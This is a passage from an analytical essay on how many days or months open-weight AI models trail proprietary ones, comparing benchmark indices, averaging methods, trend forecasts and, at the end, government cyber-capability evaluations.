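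If every point above 337 counted double, Claude Fable 5.2 would move from 368 to 399, and its lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro would grow from 31 points to 62. Kimi would still be 93 days behind. Raschka could have got the same lags from the order of the models alone.

The objections to the units apply to score gaps and to anything else that depends on the size of a point. That includes the number of days per point, forecasts that extend a line into the future, and lags read off fitted curves, which is the method scaling01 prefers. When Epoch AI reports that open-weight models have trailed by four months and 8 ECI points on average, the 8 depends on where Epoch placed Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on the scale.

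A scale can still distort lags if it gives models of different ability the same score, as a saturated test does. If the Progress Index had given Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 the same score as Kimi, the match would have moved back to 9 June and the lag at release would have been 148 days instead of 64. The index combines easy and hard tests to prevent such ties, and it still separates recent models, with scores of 323, 337 and 368, so it has evidently not saturated.

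*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) offers some evidence that the order of models is much more stable than the spacing between them. Zhu estimated the quality of AI models from 4,605 benchmark scores to measure how fast prices fall after adjusting for quality. Prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. Zhu then left out the benchmarks suspected of contamination, meaning that models may have seen the questions in training. The new ranking matched the old one almost perfectly, scoring 0.998 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. But the spacing changed enough to shift the estimated fall in prices by 0.49 log points a year, two-thirds of the original figure.

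The 0.998 figure is somewhat reassuring for lags, but it describes the ranking as a whole. Two models at the top could swap places without lowering it much, and that would be enough to change a leading open-weight model's lag.

### Several abilities and one number

A more serious objection is that ability has several dimensions, so the ranking of two models can depend on which skills the index weights most.

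A proprietary model might score 150 points in coding and 120 in factual knowledge, while an open-weight model scores 130 and 145. If the index is an average that counts both skills equally, the open-weight model leads 137.5 to 135. If coding counts twice as much as knowledge, the proprietary model leads 140 to 135. The open-weight model has therefore caught up on one index but not on the other, and rescaling either index would not remove the disagreement.

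The Intelligence Index at least has public weights, with a quarter each for knowledge work, coding, science and general questions. In an item response model, the weight of each skill depends on how many tests there are for it and how steep their slopes are. Ho and colleagues note that if a scale uses whole benchmarks instead of single questions, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight, although the questions are the same. Testers who publish many coding benchmarks can therefore push a general scale towards coding without anybody deciding that coding matters more.

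Ho and colleagues checked how well their single number predicted the scores on each benchmark. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the average R² was 0.81, so the number accounted for most of the differences between models' scores. The errors followed a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted from its overall capability, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better.

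They also cite Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, who looked for the main patterns in nearly the same data. The largest was general capability. He called the second largest "Claudiness", because Claude models tend to combine strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

Open-weight models can be just as uneven. When Artificial Analysis launched version 5, Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed overall but had the best score of any tested model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 67%. On HLE-Diamond, a set of difficult academic questions, it scored 37% and the leader scored 68%. Mistral Large 4 scores 26 overall, but its category scores in Raschka's gallery range from 13 for science to almost 41 for knowledge work, so the overall score is little help to someone choosing a model for office documents.

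A single number is probably good enough to measure how far open-weight models trail in general, since one dimension accounts for most of the variation between models. It is a poor guide to any particular skill, such as hacking, where Epoch AI finds a longer lag.

Researchers can extend item response theory to several abilities. Each model then gets a capability for each skill, and each test gets a slope for each skill. With two skills, the formula becomes:

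expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α₁C₁ + α₂C₂ − d)))

Here d is a single number for the test's overall difficulty. If the first skill were coding and the second were vision, a coding test would have a large α₁ and a small α₂, so being good at vision would barely help. Ho and colleagues suggest building versions of this kind. The program would have to estimate many more numbers from the same incomplete table of scores, and an analyst would have to name each skill it finds by looking at which tests go with it. One dimension named this way is called Claudiness.

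*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) avoids the naming problem by using written rubrics to rate how much knowledge, reasoning and other abilities each question requires. With those ratings, the researchers could predict whether a model would get an individual question right better than statistical predictors could without them. The advantage was clearest on new tasks and new benchmarks, where an average score on familiar tests is least helpful.

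Artificial Analysis takes a simpler approach and publishes separate indexes for fields such as law, medicine and engineering. But these indexes rely largely on its current tests, so they have the same problem with old models as the Intelligence Index.

With several scales there is no single frontier, and Raschka's procedure gives a separate lag for each skill. An analyst who wanted one lag would have to choose a rule. The lag would usually be longer if counted from the first proprietary model to match the open-weight model in any skill, and shorter if counted from the first to match it in every skill. If command-line work counts as a skill, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have had no match under the second rule on 27 October, because no proprietary model that Artificial Analysis had tested equalled its score on Terminal-Bench.

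## Lags found with other overall measures

Epoch AI has estimated the average lag of open-weight models at about a year in 2024, three months in 2025 and four months in 2026. Mozilla puts it at 4.4 months. Raschka found the best open-weight model 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind a month later. The figures differ partly because the analysts used different rules for deciding when a model has caught up, and partly because some of them averaged over long periods while Raschka measured on particular days.

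### Why the first estimate was a year

TIME reported the first analysis in late 2024. Ben Cottier, who led it, said the best open models matched the performance of closed ones about a year later. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. On a later page, Epoch AI gives its previous estimate as 5 to 22 months, which probably comes from the same analysis.

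In October 2025 Epoch AI repeated the calculation with the ECI. The average lag since January 2023 was 3.5 months (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3 months), which the page's summary rounds to three. The average score gap was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14.

Much of the fall in the estimated lag from a year to three months seems to come from the choice of starting point. The 16-month lag for Llama 3.1 405B runs from OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023. Raschka's 71-day lag for the same model runs from May 2024, apparently from the release of GPT-4o. In the October 2025 analysis, Epoch AI rated Llama 3.1 405B level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released only 33 days before it.

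The 16 months measure how long downloadable models took to reach GPT-4's level. The 71 and 33 days measure how long before Llama's release the frontier was at Llama's own, higher level. The figures differ so much because the frontier barely moved in the year after GPT-4. On the October 2025 scores, GPT-4 has 126 points and Claude 3 Opus, released almost a year later, has 127. Llama has 128, which places it just past that period of little progress.

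The periods also overlap, which makes it unlikely that open-weight models simply caught up between the two analyses. If they had been a year behind throughout 2023 and 2024, then closed the gap completely on 1 January 2025, the average daily lag from January 2023 to October 2025 would still have been more than eight months. Epoch's figure of 3.5 months is far lower, although Epoch averaged in a different way, so this is only a rough check.

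In its early work, Epoch AI also compared models on single tests. OpenAI's o1 beat the best downloadable model of the time, Microsoft's Phi-4, by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and by 29 points on the hardest level of a mathematics test. Converting these score gaps into months would require knowing when a proprietary model first matched Phi-4's scores.

### Averaging over scores and averaging over days

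Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, updated Epoch's estimate with data from 1 January to 28 May 2026. They found an average lag of four months, for which they give no confidence interval, and an average score gap of 8 points (90% confidence interval: 7 to 11).

The two ECI estimates average over different things. For the October figure, Epoch AI drew one line for the best proprietary score over time and another for the best open-weight score, then measured the horizontal distance between them at each score. Each score counted once, no matter how long open-weight models stayed at it. Scores that only proprietary models had reached didn't count, because the open-weight line didn't extend that far. GPT-5 was at 150 by then and the best open-weight model with a score was at about 140, so the average left out the top ten points of the scale.

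For the May figure, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day of the period and found the last date on which the frontier model had not been significantly better. A long wait for a new open-weight model therefore raises the average lag. The rise from three months to four may be partly or wholly due to this change in method, so it is weak evidence that open-weight models fell further behind.

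Missing scores affect both estimates. In October, Epoch AI noted that gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2 had too few test results for an ECI score and were probably better than the best open-weight model that had one. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released on 24 April 2026, has no score in the table published with the May estimate. On the Intelligence Index, yaroslavvb puts that model 2.2 months behind Claude Sonnet 4.6, the smallest lag on that tracker. Leaving it out may have made open-weight models look worse in the last five weeks of Epoch's period. Epoch worries more about understating the lag, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and companies sometimes hold back their best proprietary models.

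### Mozilla's estimate from the length of tasks

Mozilla used data from METR, a research group that times skilled people on tasks, then gives the same tasks to AI agents. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes 50% of the time.

Mozilla fitted trends to these horizons and found that open-weight models reach a given length of task about 4.4 months after proprietary ones. Proprietary models' horizons double every 5.5 months in the same fit, so the lag can be turned into a difference in task length:

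2^(4.4 / 5.5) = 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

On a given day, the best proprietary model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight model can. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours, so the best open-weight model of the same date would have a horizon of about seven. This gap is easier to picture than 8 points on the ECI because hours of work are a familiar unit.

Mozilla tells buyers that open-weight and closed models are both adequate for tasks under eight hours, and that neither is adequate for tasks over twelve. This overstates how reliable both are, since a model fails half the time on tasks as long as its time horizon.

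The 4.4-month figure is also less exact than it looks. Mozilla calls its calculation a "simplified reproduction", and it found that open-weight models' horizons double every 3.9 months, while those of proprietary models double every 5.5 months. Because the two trends have different slopes, the lag depends on where along them one measures it. Still, the result is close to Epoch's four months and comes from a different kind of measurement, which is some reason to believe that both are about right.

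### Chinese and American models

Mozilla compared open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country, but Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* presented the resulting lag as the one between Chinese open-weight models and the American frontier. These two comparisons can give quite different results, though the headline was close to correct in September, when the leading open-weight models were Chinese.

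Epoch AI has separately measured the gap between Chinese and American models, using scores up to December 2025. For each day, it took the best Chinese model, open or not, and counted the time since the best American model had scored no higher, treating scores within one ECI point as equal. From 2023, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from 4 to 14 months. The gap was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. By December 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, from April 2025.

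Epoch AI says the gap between Chinese and American models closely resembles the one between open-weight and proprietary models, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. But its averages for nearly the same years are seven months for the national gap and 3.5 months for the open-weight gap. Some of the difference comes from the methods, since the national figure is an average over days and uses a different rule for ties. Some probably comes from Meta, whose Llama 3.1 405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet in July 2024, which cut the open-weight lag to almost nothing but did not change the Chinese lag.

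Chinese companies also make proprietary models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which customers can use only through a service. In the table behind the national comparison, Qwen3-Max scores 145.28 and Alibaba's best open-weight model scores 145.26.

The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro this autumn is a clearer example of how the Chinese and open-weight lags can differ. When Moonshot opened the model to the public on 23 October, the best Chinese model was 52 days behind the frontier on Raschka's scale. The best open-weight model was up to 183 days behind, because Moonshot had not yet published the new weights. The first figure is the one to use for judging how China's laboratories are doing, while a security agency worried about what anyone can download should use the second and count American and French models too.

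### What happens between releases

Because the current lag keeps growing between releases, its average over a period is usually higher than the lag at release. If a model is L days behind at release and holds the open-weight record for n days, the average over those days is:

average current lag = L + (n − 1) / 2

Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights followed 100 days later. If no other open-weight model had beaten Kimi K3 in between, the average lag over those days would have been 95 + 99/2, or 144.5 days. The lags at the two releases, 95 and 64 days, are well below what a user of open-weight models would have experienced on a typical day that autumn.

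GLM-5.3 or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash may have beaten Kimi K3 during that time, so 144.5 days is an upper limit. For example, if GLM-5.3 had come out on 15 August and matched Claude Fable 5, which dates from 9 June, the lag would have dropped from 113 days to 67, then climbed to 147 by 3 November. The average over the whole period would have been about 106 days, still more than 95.

A new record does not always shorten the lag. Epoch's scores from the spring show this:

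| Open-weight model | Weights public | ECI score | First proprietary match | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5 | 173 days |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 149.9 | GPT-5 | 243 days |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153 days |

The lags in the table come from applying Raschka's procedure to Epoch AI's published scores. GLM-5.1 scored higher than Kimi K2.5, but both scored just below GPT-5, so the count still started from GPT-5's release on 7 August 2025. The current lag was 242 days on the day before GLM-5.1's release and 243 on the day of release. It fell only when Kimi K2.6 passed GPT-5 two weeks later.

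The formula allows a rough comparison between Raschka's releases and the averages. The four releases in his text that led the open-weight field when they came out were 71, 130, 95 and 64 days behind, or 90 days on average. If a new leader appears every 60 to 100 days, the wait between leaders adds 30 to 50 days to the average lag. The average current lag is then 120 to 140 days, or about four to four and a half months. Epoch's May estimate and Mozilla's both fall in that range, though partly by luck, because the three use different scales and Epoch is more generous about ties. Still, the difference between Raschka's figure of about three months and Epoch's four can be explained without assuming that either made a mistake.

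Raschka's 93 days will become 120 on 30 December if no open-weight model better than Kimi K3.1 Pro comes out first.

### How a point or two changes the lag

Kimi K2.6's score of 151.6 puts it between GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, so by Raschka's procedure it was 153 days behind at release. With a slightly different score, the same model on the same day would have had a very different lag:

| Score on 20 April 2026 | First proprietary match | Match released | Lag at release |
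|---|---|---|---|
| 150.0 | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 256 days |
| 150.2 | GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 195 days |
| 151.6 (published score) | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153 days |
| 154.0 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 130 days |
| 155.0 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 74 days |

A score 1.6 points lower adds 103 days to the lag. GLM-5.1 needed only 0.3 more points to pass both GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, which would have cut its lag from 243 days to 140.

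These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6 a range of 148.4 to 159.3. At the bottom, the model would be 256 days behind, and at the top it would be ahead of every proprietary model available that day. The uncertainty in the lag is probably smaller than this, because the errors in different models' scores are partly shared. Gemini 3 Pro's range, 150.8 to 161.4, is about as wide and is skewed in the same direction. If the hardest benchmarks are more difficult than Epoch estimates, both models are better than their scores indicate, and the gap between them hardly changes.

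Epoch allows for this by comparing models in pairs. It randomly samples its benchmark results with replacement to make a new set of the same size, refits the whole scale, and notes which of the two models scores higher. It repeats this many times and counts the open-weight model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the repeats.

That rule is generous, since an open-weight model that loses in 94 out of 100 repeats counts as level. It also favours models with few test results, because their scores vary more between repeats and are more likely to come out ahead in a few. Epoch reports that requiring the open-weight model to have the higher score would have raised the average lag for early 2026 from four months to six.

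The six-month figure is more comparable to Raschka's, because he doesn't allow for ties either. The last day on which the frontier model scored lower than the open-weight model is the day before a proprietary model first matched it. Epoch AI therefore uses nearly the same rule but finds a longer average lag for early 2026 than Raschka's releases suggest. Epoch likens the 8-point gap to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart, and this fits the longer figure.

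Open-weight models were roughly four months behind if given the benefit of the doubt, and six months behind if not. That difference matters a good deal to someone judging how much warning a new proprietary model gives before open-weight models catch up.

### The same rule on different scales

The same rule can give some releases very different lags on different scales. Raschka matches DeepSeek-R1 to OpenAI's o1-preview, which puts R1 130 days behind at release. On the ECI, R1 scores 139.9 and o1-preview 136.0, so R1 is matched to the full version of o1 instead. Epoch AI dates that model to 17 December 2024, which makes R1's lag 34 days.

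The lag estimates differ even more for DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024. yaroslavvb matches it to Claude 3 Opus on the Intelligence Index and gets a lag of 9.8 months. On the ECI, it scores well above Claude 3 Opus, and the first proprietary model to match it is o1-preview, released 105 days earlier. The ECI is probably the better guide here because the tests behind yaroslavvb's figures separate older models poorly.

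Epoch's October 2025 scores give Llama 3.1 405B a lag of 71 days, the same as Raschka's figure. Llama has 128.05 points, just below GPT-4o's 128.42. With half a point more, it would have passed GPT-4o and been 33 days behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Changing the scale moved R1's lag by about three months and DeepSeek V3's by more than six. No dispute over release dates moved any of Raschka's figures by more than about three weeks. A single model's lag is therefore much less certain than a count in days makes it look, and "93 days" is better read as "about three months, on this index".

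## Comparisons test by test, and whether the lag is shrinking

In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) drew a straight line through the shrinking lag of open-weight models and projected that it would reach zero on the date in the title. Raschka happened to publish on that day and found a lag of 93 days. Others who tracked the lag in 2026 thought it was steady, cyclical or, on some tests, growing.

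### The line that reached zero

A June 2026 forecast by Jamie Dborin applies almost the same rule as Raschka's count to the Intelligence Index. Dborin is a founder of Doubleword, a company that sells services for running AI models and would probably gain if open-weight models caught up. The lag began to shrink around the summer of 2024, and the line of best fit reaches zero about six months after the forecast was written. Dborin also gives reasons to doubt the forecast.

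No open-weight model had caught up by 3 December. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 31 points behind Claude Fable 5.2 on the Progress Index. Dborin had used a different index, so Raschka's count is not a strict test of the forecast, but Kimi also trails on the Intelligence Index. Fable 5.2 scores 65 on it, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, and Kimi scored 46 when version 5 of the index came out in October.

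The forecast had looked much better a few days before version 5, when Kimi was only three points behind the leader. Then Artificial Analysis added two tests, upgraded three others and dropped three, and the gap grew to 12 points although the models were the same. One of the new tests, Terminal-Bench-Science, has a model carry out scientific research tasks by typing commands. Kimi scored 34% on it and the leader 63%.

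On the older version, Raschka's procedure would start the count from Claude Opus 5.5, which came out after Fable 5.1 and by 23 October. The lag on 3 December would then have been between 41 and 93 days. The forecast was wrong on either version, but the size of the error depends on which one is used. Artificial Analysis now uses the Progress Index for its own charts of open-weight and proprietary models over time.

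Even when the tests stay the same, the date at which such a line reaches zero depends heavily on the last few releases. yaroslavvb, who used the Intelligence Index in the same month as Dborin, found a lag of 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 in June. A straight line from the first figure to the April one reaches zero in September 2026, while a line from the first figure to the June one reaches zero in spring 2027. Dborin fitted a line to all the points, which is steadier than using two. But if the lag falls quickly and then levels off, as it seems to in yaroslavvb's figures, the early fall can keep a fitted line heading towards zero long after the lag has stopped shrinking.

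The doubling times that Mozilla fitted to METR's task lengths imply yet another date. Proprietary models led by 0.8 of a doubling, and if both trends continue, that lead disappears after:

0.8 / (1/3.9 − 1/5.5) ≈ 10.7 months

Counting from September 2026, open-weight models would catch up in about August 2027. Mozilla does not make this forecast, and there is little reason to trust it more than Dborin's. Both calculations imply that open-weight models would then lead by a margin that grows every month, and nothing in the data explains why they would pull away from the companies they have been following.

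### Eighteen tests instead of one index

Artificial Analysis publishes results for many benchmarks, and Dborin repeated the calculation on 18 of them. The average lag stayed almost flat for the whole period, at just under five months. The lag in coding changed the most, falling from 15 months to one or two. On most of the other tests, the lag grew moderately.

Small increases in the lag on most tests can cancel out a large drop on one. If the coding lag fell by 13.5 months, the average over 18 tests would fall by 0.75 months, and the other 17 lags would need to rise by only about 0.8 months each to cancel that out. An index that gives coding a lot of weight could therefore show open-weight models catching up while they fall slightly further behind on most other tests. The 18 results also overlap somewhat, because at least one of them, the coding index, combines multiple tests.

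The flat average predicted December's lag better than the falling line did, since it at least implied that a lag of some months would remain. Raschka's three-month lag is shorter than five months, but it comes from a single combined scale. A model can be level with the frontier on such a scale while being a year behind on one test and ahead on another.

In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) had argued in February that the lag was steady at about six months. He wrote that every four to six months a new open-weight release sets off talk that open models are closer to the frontier than ever, which he finds overblown. He builds open models and calls himself one of their biggest advocates, so he has no obvious motive to play down their progress. But he gives no calculation for the six months, so his figure is best read as an informed judgement.

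Lambert also predicted that coding would be the one field where open models stayed close behind. Coding is easy to train for because public code is plentiful and a computer can check whether a program works. Dborin's results four months later fit this prediction well.

Other long-run estimates also describe a fairly steady lag. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape* summarises a talk in which a speaker from Artificial Analysis put the lag at roughly three to nine months since mid-2023, with open-weight models keeping pace. Epoch AI's averages of three months and, later, four months are within that range. But the range is so wide that a lag could halve or double within it and still count as steady.

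### Why recent catch-up times look short

RedMonk's *Open and Closed* (2026) measures how long open-weight models took to match each of several well-known proprietary models, which can also show whether open-weight developers are getting faster. It uses older tests, including MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), HumanEval (short programming problems) and GPQA Diamond.

| Proprietary model | Test | Open developer that matched it | Time taken |
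|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | MMLU | Alibaba (Qwen) | 18 months |
| GPT-4 | HumanEval and MATH | Meta (Llama) | 13 months |
| GPT-4o | HumanEval | Meta (Llama) | 2 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | GPQA Diamond | DeepSeek | 3 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | SWE-bench Verified | MiniMax | 1 month |

Open models took at most seven months to match GPT-4o on the older tests. RedMonk concludes that catch-up times seem to be getting shorter, but warns that developers reported most of the scores themselves and that other tests might give different results.

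The catch-up times for Opus 4.6 could be no longer than about three months, because Anthropic released the model on 5 February 2026 and RedMonk published its comparison on 15 May. Tests on which open models were still behind have no catch-up time yet. These include MMLU, where RedMonk notes that no open model came close to Opus 4.6. If open models took 18 months to catch up, as they did with GPT-4, this kind of comparison could not show it until August 2027.

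The drop from 13 months to two on HumanEval also overstates how much faster Meta became at catching up. Meta caught up with GPT-4 in April 2024, 13 months after its release, and with GPT-4o in July 2024, two months after its release. Meta cannot have become six times as fast in three months. The frontier had moved slowly in the year after GPT-4, so a model that passed GPT-4 was already close to GPT-4o.

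According to RedMonk's figures, DeepSeek-R1 was ahead of every other model, open or closed, on GPQA Diamond when it came out in January 2025. A Gemini model overtook it a few months later, and open models took almost a year to close the gap.

### Three eras of jumping ahead and catching up

SemiAnalysis thinks a single trend line is unsuitable because jumps like Gemini's keep happening. A proprietary developer finds a way to make models much more useful and pulls ahead. Other laboratories then work out what it did, copy it and close the gap, partly by distillation. SemiAnalysis divides the history into eras of early scaling, reasoning models, and agents, which carry out long tasks with tools. Each era has its own tests and its own 100-point scale.

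| Era | Early proprietary model | Open-weight model that caught up | Its score | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo (75.7) | Llama 3.1 405B | 86 | about 17 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 78 | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 56.3 | 4.8 months |
| Agents | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 72.4 | 6 months |

The 17 months run from March 2023, when OpenAI first offered GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers, to July 2024. The other times are SemiAnalysis's own figures. At the start of the first era, the best open-weight model, Llama 2 70B, was 35.8 points behind. At the start of the second, DeepSeek-R1 was 12.1 points behind, and DeepSeek's May 2025 update closed the gap.

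SemiAnalysis concludes from these times that open-weight models take half as long to catch up in each new era, and calls the pattern "remarkably consistent". The times, 17, 8.5 and 4.8 months, do roughly halve at each step. But the pattern is based on only three numbers and depends on which model marks the start of each era.

SemiAnalysis starts the agent era with Opus 4.5 because most experts see it as the first reliable agent, although GPT-5.2 scored higher on the chosen tests. Starting with GPT-5.2 instead makes the lag for that era six months, less than a third below the previous era's. The first era's lag depends even more on the choice of model. SemiAnalysis treats DeepSeek V3, which scored 94.1 in December 2024, as the match for GPT-4o, which scored 95.5, a lag of about seven months. Using GPT-4o for the first era and GPT-5.2 for the third gives lags of roughly seven, 8.5 and six months,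 which show no clear trend.

Part of the cycle also results from how SemiAnalysis defines an era. A new era begins when a proprietary model does something that earlier ones could not, and SemiAnalysis then switches to tests of that new ability. Open-weight models are almost bound to look far behind then. The time they take to match the first model of an era is also a poor measure of their distance from the latest one. Kimi K2.6, for example, passed Opus 4.5 with a score of only 56.3 out of 100, which leaves room for newer models to score much higher.

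SemiAnalysis considers the objection that its recent lag times are short because Anthropic and OpenAI now spend longer on safety testing, which gives rivals a head start. It replies that GPT-4 was released 218 days after it finished training, while the gap for the model behind Fable 5 was at most about 114 days. The delay shrank in those two examples, so it would not explain a falling lag. However, neither model is in the table, and a longer delay for Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 would still shorten the measured lag.

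The cycles are more convincing than the halving. Mozilla also writes that the gap "resets every release cycle", and Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, says the focus of benchmarks shifts every 12 to 18 months, from chat and mathematics to code and now to office work in fields such as accounting and law. Some of the movement in the gap probably comes from changes to the tests. When open-weight models have nearly caught up on the current tests, those tests are often close to saturated, and a testing firm replaces them with harder ones. This is how the gap jumped from 3 points to 12 in October.

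### Tests with much longer lags

Open-weight models have trailed by far more on some tests than on the overall indices. One such test is WeirdML, Håvard Ihle's set of unusual machine-learning tasks, which models solve by writing programs. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, a post from the summer of 2025, covers 19 tasks and models going back to GPT-4. Each model usually got five runs at each task. It could revise its program during a run, and its best result from each run counted.

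Llama 3.1 405B took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML. OpenAI's o1-preview then opened a new gap in September 2024. Neither DeepSeek-R1 nor DeepSeek's May 2025 update closed it, and Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 only roughly equalled DeepSeek. Eleven months after o1-preview, no open-weight model had caught up, and the post suggested that the gap was not shrinking. It called its conclusions tentative because they rested on very little data.

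The time open-weight models took to match o1-preview therefore varies widely by test. Raschka puts DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind, apparently counting from o1-preview's launch on 12 September 2024. SemiAnalysis finds that R1 fell short of o1-preview and that open-weight models took 8.5 months from that launch to match it. On WeirdML, they took more than 11 months from the same date.

Ihle (2026) extended the comparison to 17 tests in May. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months behind on private tests. In Ihle's data, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and had since grown on both kinds of test. Dborin's line through the Intelligence Index instead shows the gap shrinking over the same period.

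Part of the difference comes from how Ihle counts. He divides each test into steps, usually of five percentage points, and measures how long open-weight models took to reach each step after a proprietary model did. Suppose proprietary models passed 35% in January and 40% in June, and the first open-weight model to pass either mark scored 42% in November. Ihle would record two lags, one of ten months and one of five. Raschka would look for the first proprietary model to reach 42%, which cannot have come before June, and record a lag of at most five months.

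Ihle's method measures how long each gap stayed open, including gaps that a new model closes on its way to a higher score. One of his data points therefore gives Kimi K2.5 a lag of about ten months, although the model as a whole was closer to the frontier. His lags should be longer than Raschka's even on identical scores. The method does not explain the difference between public and private tests, because he treats both the same way, and it probably does not explain the growth in the lag since early 2025 either.

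The growth is still uncertain. The 17 tests yield only about 110 usable data points, spread over several years. Many tests lack results for important models, so Ihle had to judge, with help from an AI model, whether an untested model would have crossed a step sooner. People who run private tests often use outside companies to host the open-weight models, and a faulty setup can lower a model's score unnoticed.

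Lambert said that in April 2026 open-weight models were very far behind on WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI, but did surprisingly well on many other tests. Depending on which tests are listed, a reader could reach almost any view of the trend. Dborin saw coding improve most among the 18 tests from Artificial Analysis. WeirdML is also largely a coding test, but its tasks are meant to be unfamiliar, which may be why progress on ordinary coding tests did not carry over to it.

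### What Raschka's five lags can show

Raschka does not say that the lag is growing or shrinking. The lags at release in his text are 71, 130, 95, 64 and 175 days, in order of date, and it is tempting to look for a trend in them. A straight line fitted to the five by least squares, the usual method, rises by about ten days a year. Leaving out one or two releases changes its direction:

| Releases included | Change in the fitted lag |
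|---|---|
| All five | up 10 days a year |
| Without Amazon Ergo | down 8 days a year |
| Without Ergo and Llama 3.1 405B | down 32 days a year |

There is a good case for leaving out Ergo, which was never the best open-weight model. Across the other four releases, the lag shrinks by eight days a year, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 85 days a year to a rise of about 70. Over the 27 months that these releases cover, the data are consistent with the lag shrinking by half a year or growing by five months. Even this interval assumes that the releases are a fair sample, but Raschka chose them because they were notable.

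The five figures also leave a gap of eighteen months between DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3, so the lag could have doubled and come back down in that time without affecting them. Something like this may have happened, since the record-setting releases of spring 2026 were 153 to 243 days behind when Raschka's rule is applied to Epoch AI's scores, though those scores use a different scale.

More data points would help only if someone chose them by a fixed rule. yaroslavvb does this by including only record-setting releases, but uses an index that separates the older models poorly. Applying the same rule to the Progress Index would give a trend for general ability that did not depend on anyone's choice of flagships. Coding and unfamiliar problems would still need separate trends because, judging by the evidence from 2025 and 2026, their lags have moved in different directions.

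## Tests of particular skills, and the time defenders have

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested AI models for hacking ability since 2023. In July 2026 it published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail the frontier in that skill. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months. AISI's internal tests had found a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

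### Short tasks and simulated networks

AISI's "narrow cyber tasks" each test a single skill, such as finding a flaw in a program, attacking a website or breaking weak cryptography. Of the 70 tasks in the study, 18 suit people with a technical background and little security experience, 25 suit people with one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task.

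At all four levels of difficulty, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well on these tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro, from April, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

A "cyber range" is a simulated computer network with weaknesses planted in it, which a model has to attack without help. AISI's range called The Last Ones imitates a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older.

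DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same network. Sonnet 4.5 was seven months older and was not the best model at hacking even at its release, so V4 Pro's lag on this test was more than seven months. The published range of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits V4 Pro.

AISI gives the network results less weight than the short tasks because it has only a few ranges. It also cannot tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long task. The ranges have no defenders watching for intruders, which makes them easier to break into than a well-protected company's network. But AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it did not tune its setup to get the best performance from them.

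Open-weight models' lag had fallen from between six and ten months to between four and seven, but AISI warned against projecting that trend forward. GLM-5.2 had matched proprietary models from February or earlier. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest gains in hacking ability that AISI had recorded, and in July nobody knew how long open-weight developers would need to match them.

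### How CAISI got eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests models on a wider set of skills. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and found that it trailed the frontier by about eight months across hacking, software engineering, natural science, mathematics and abstract reasoning.

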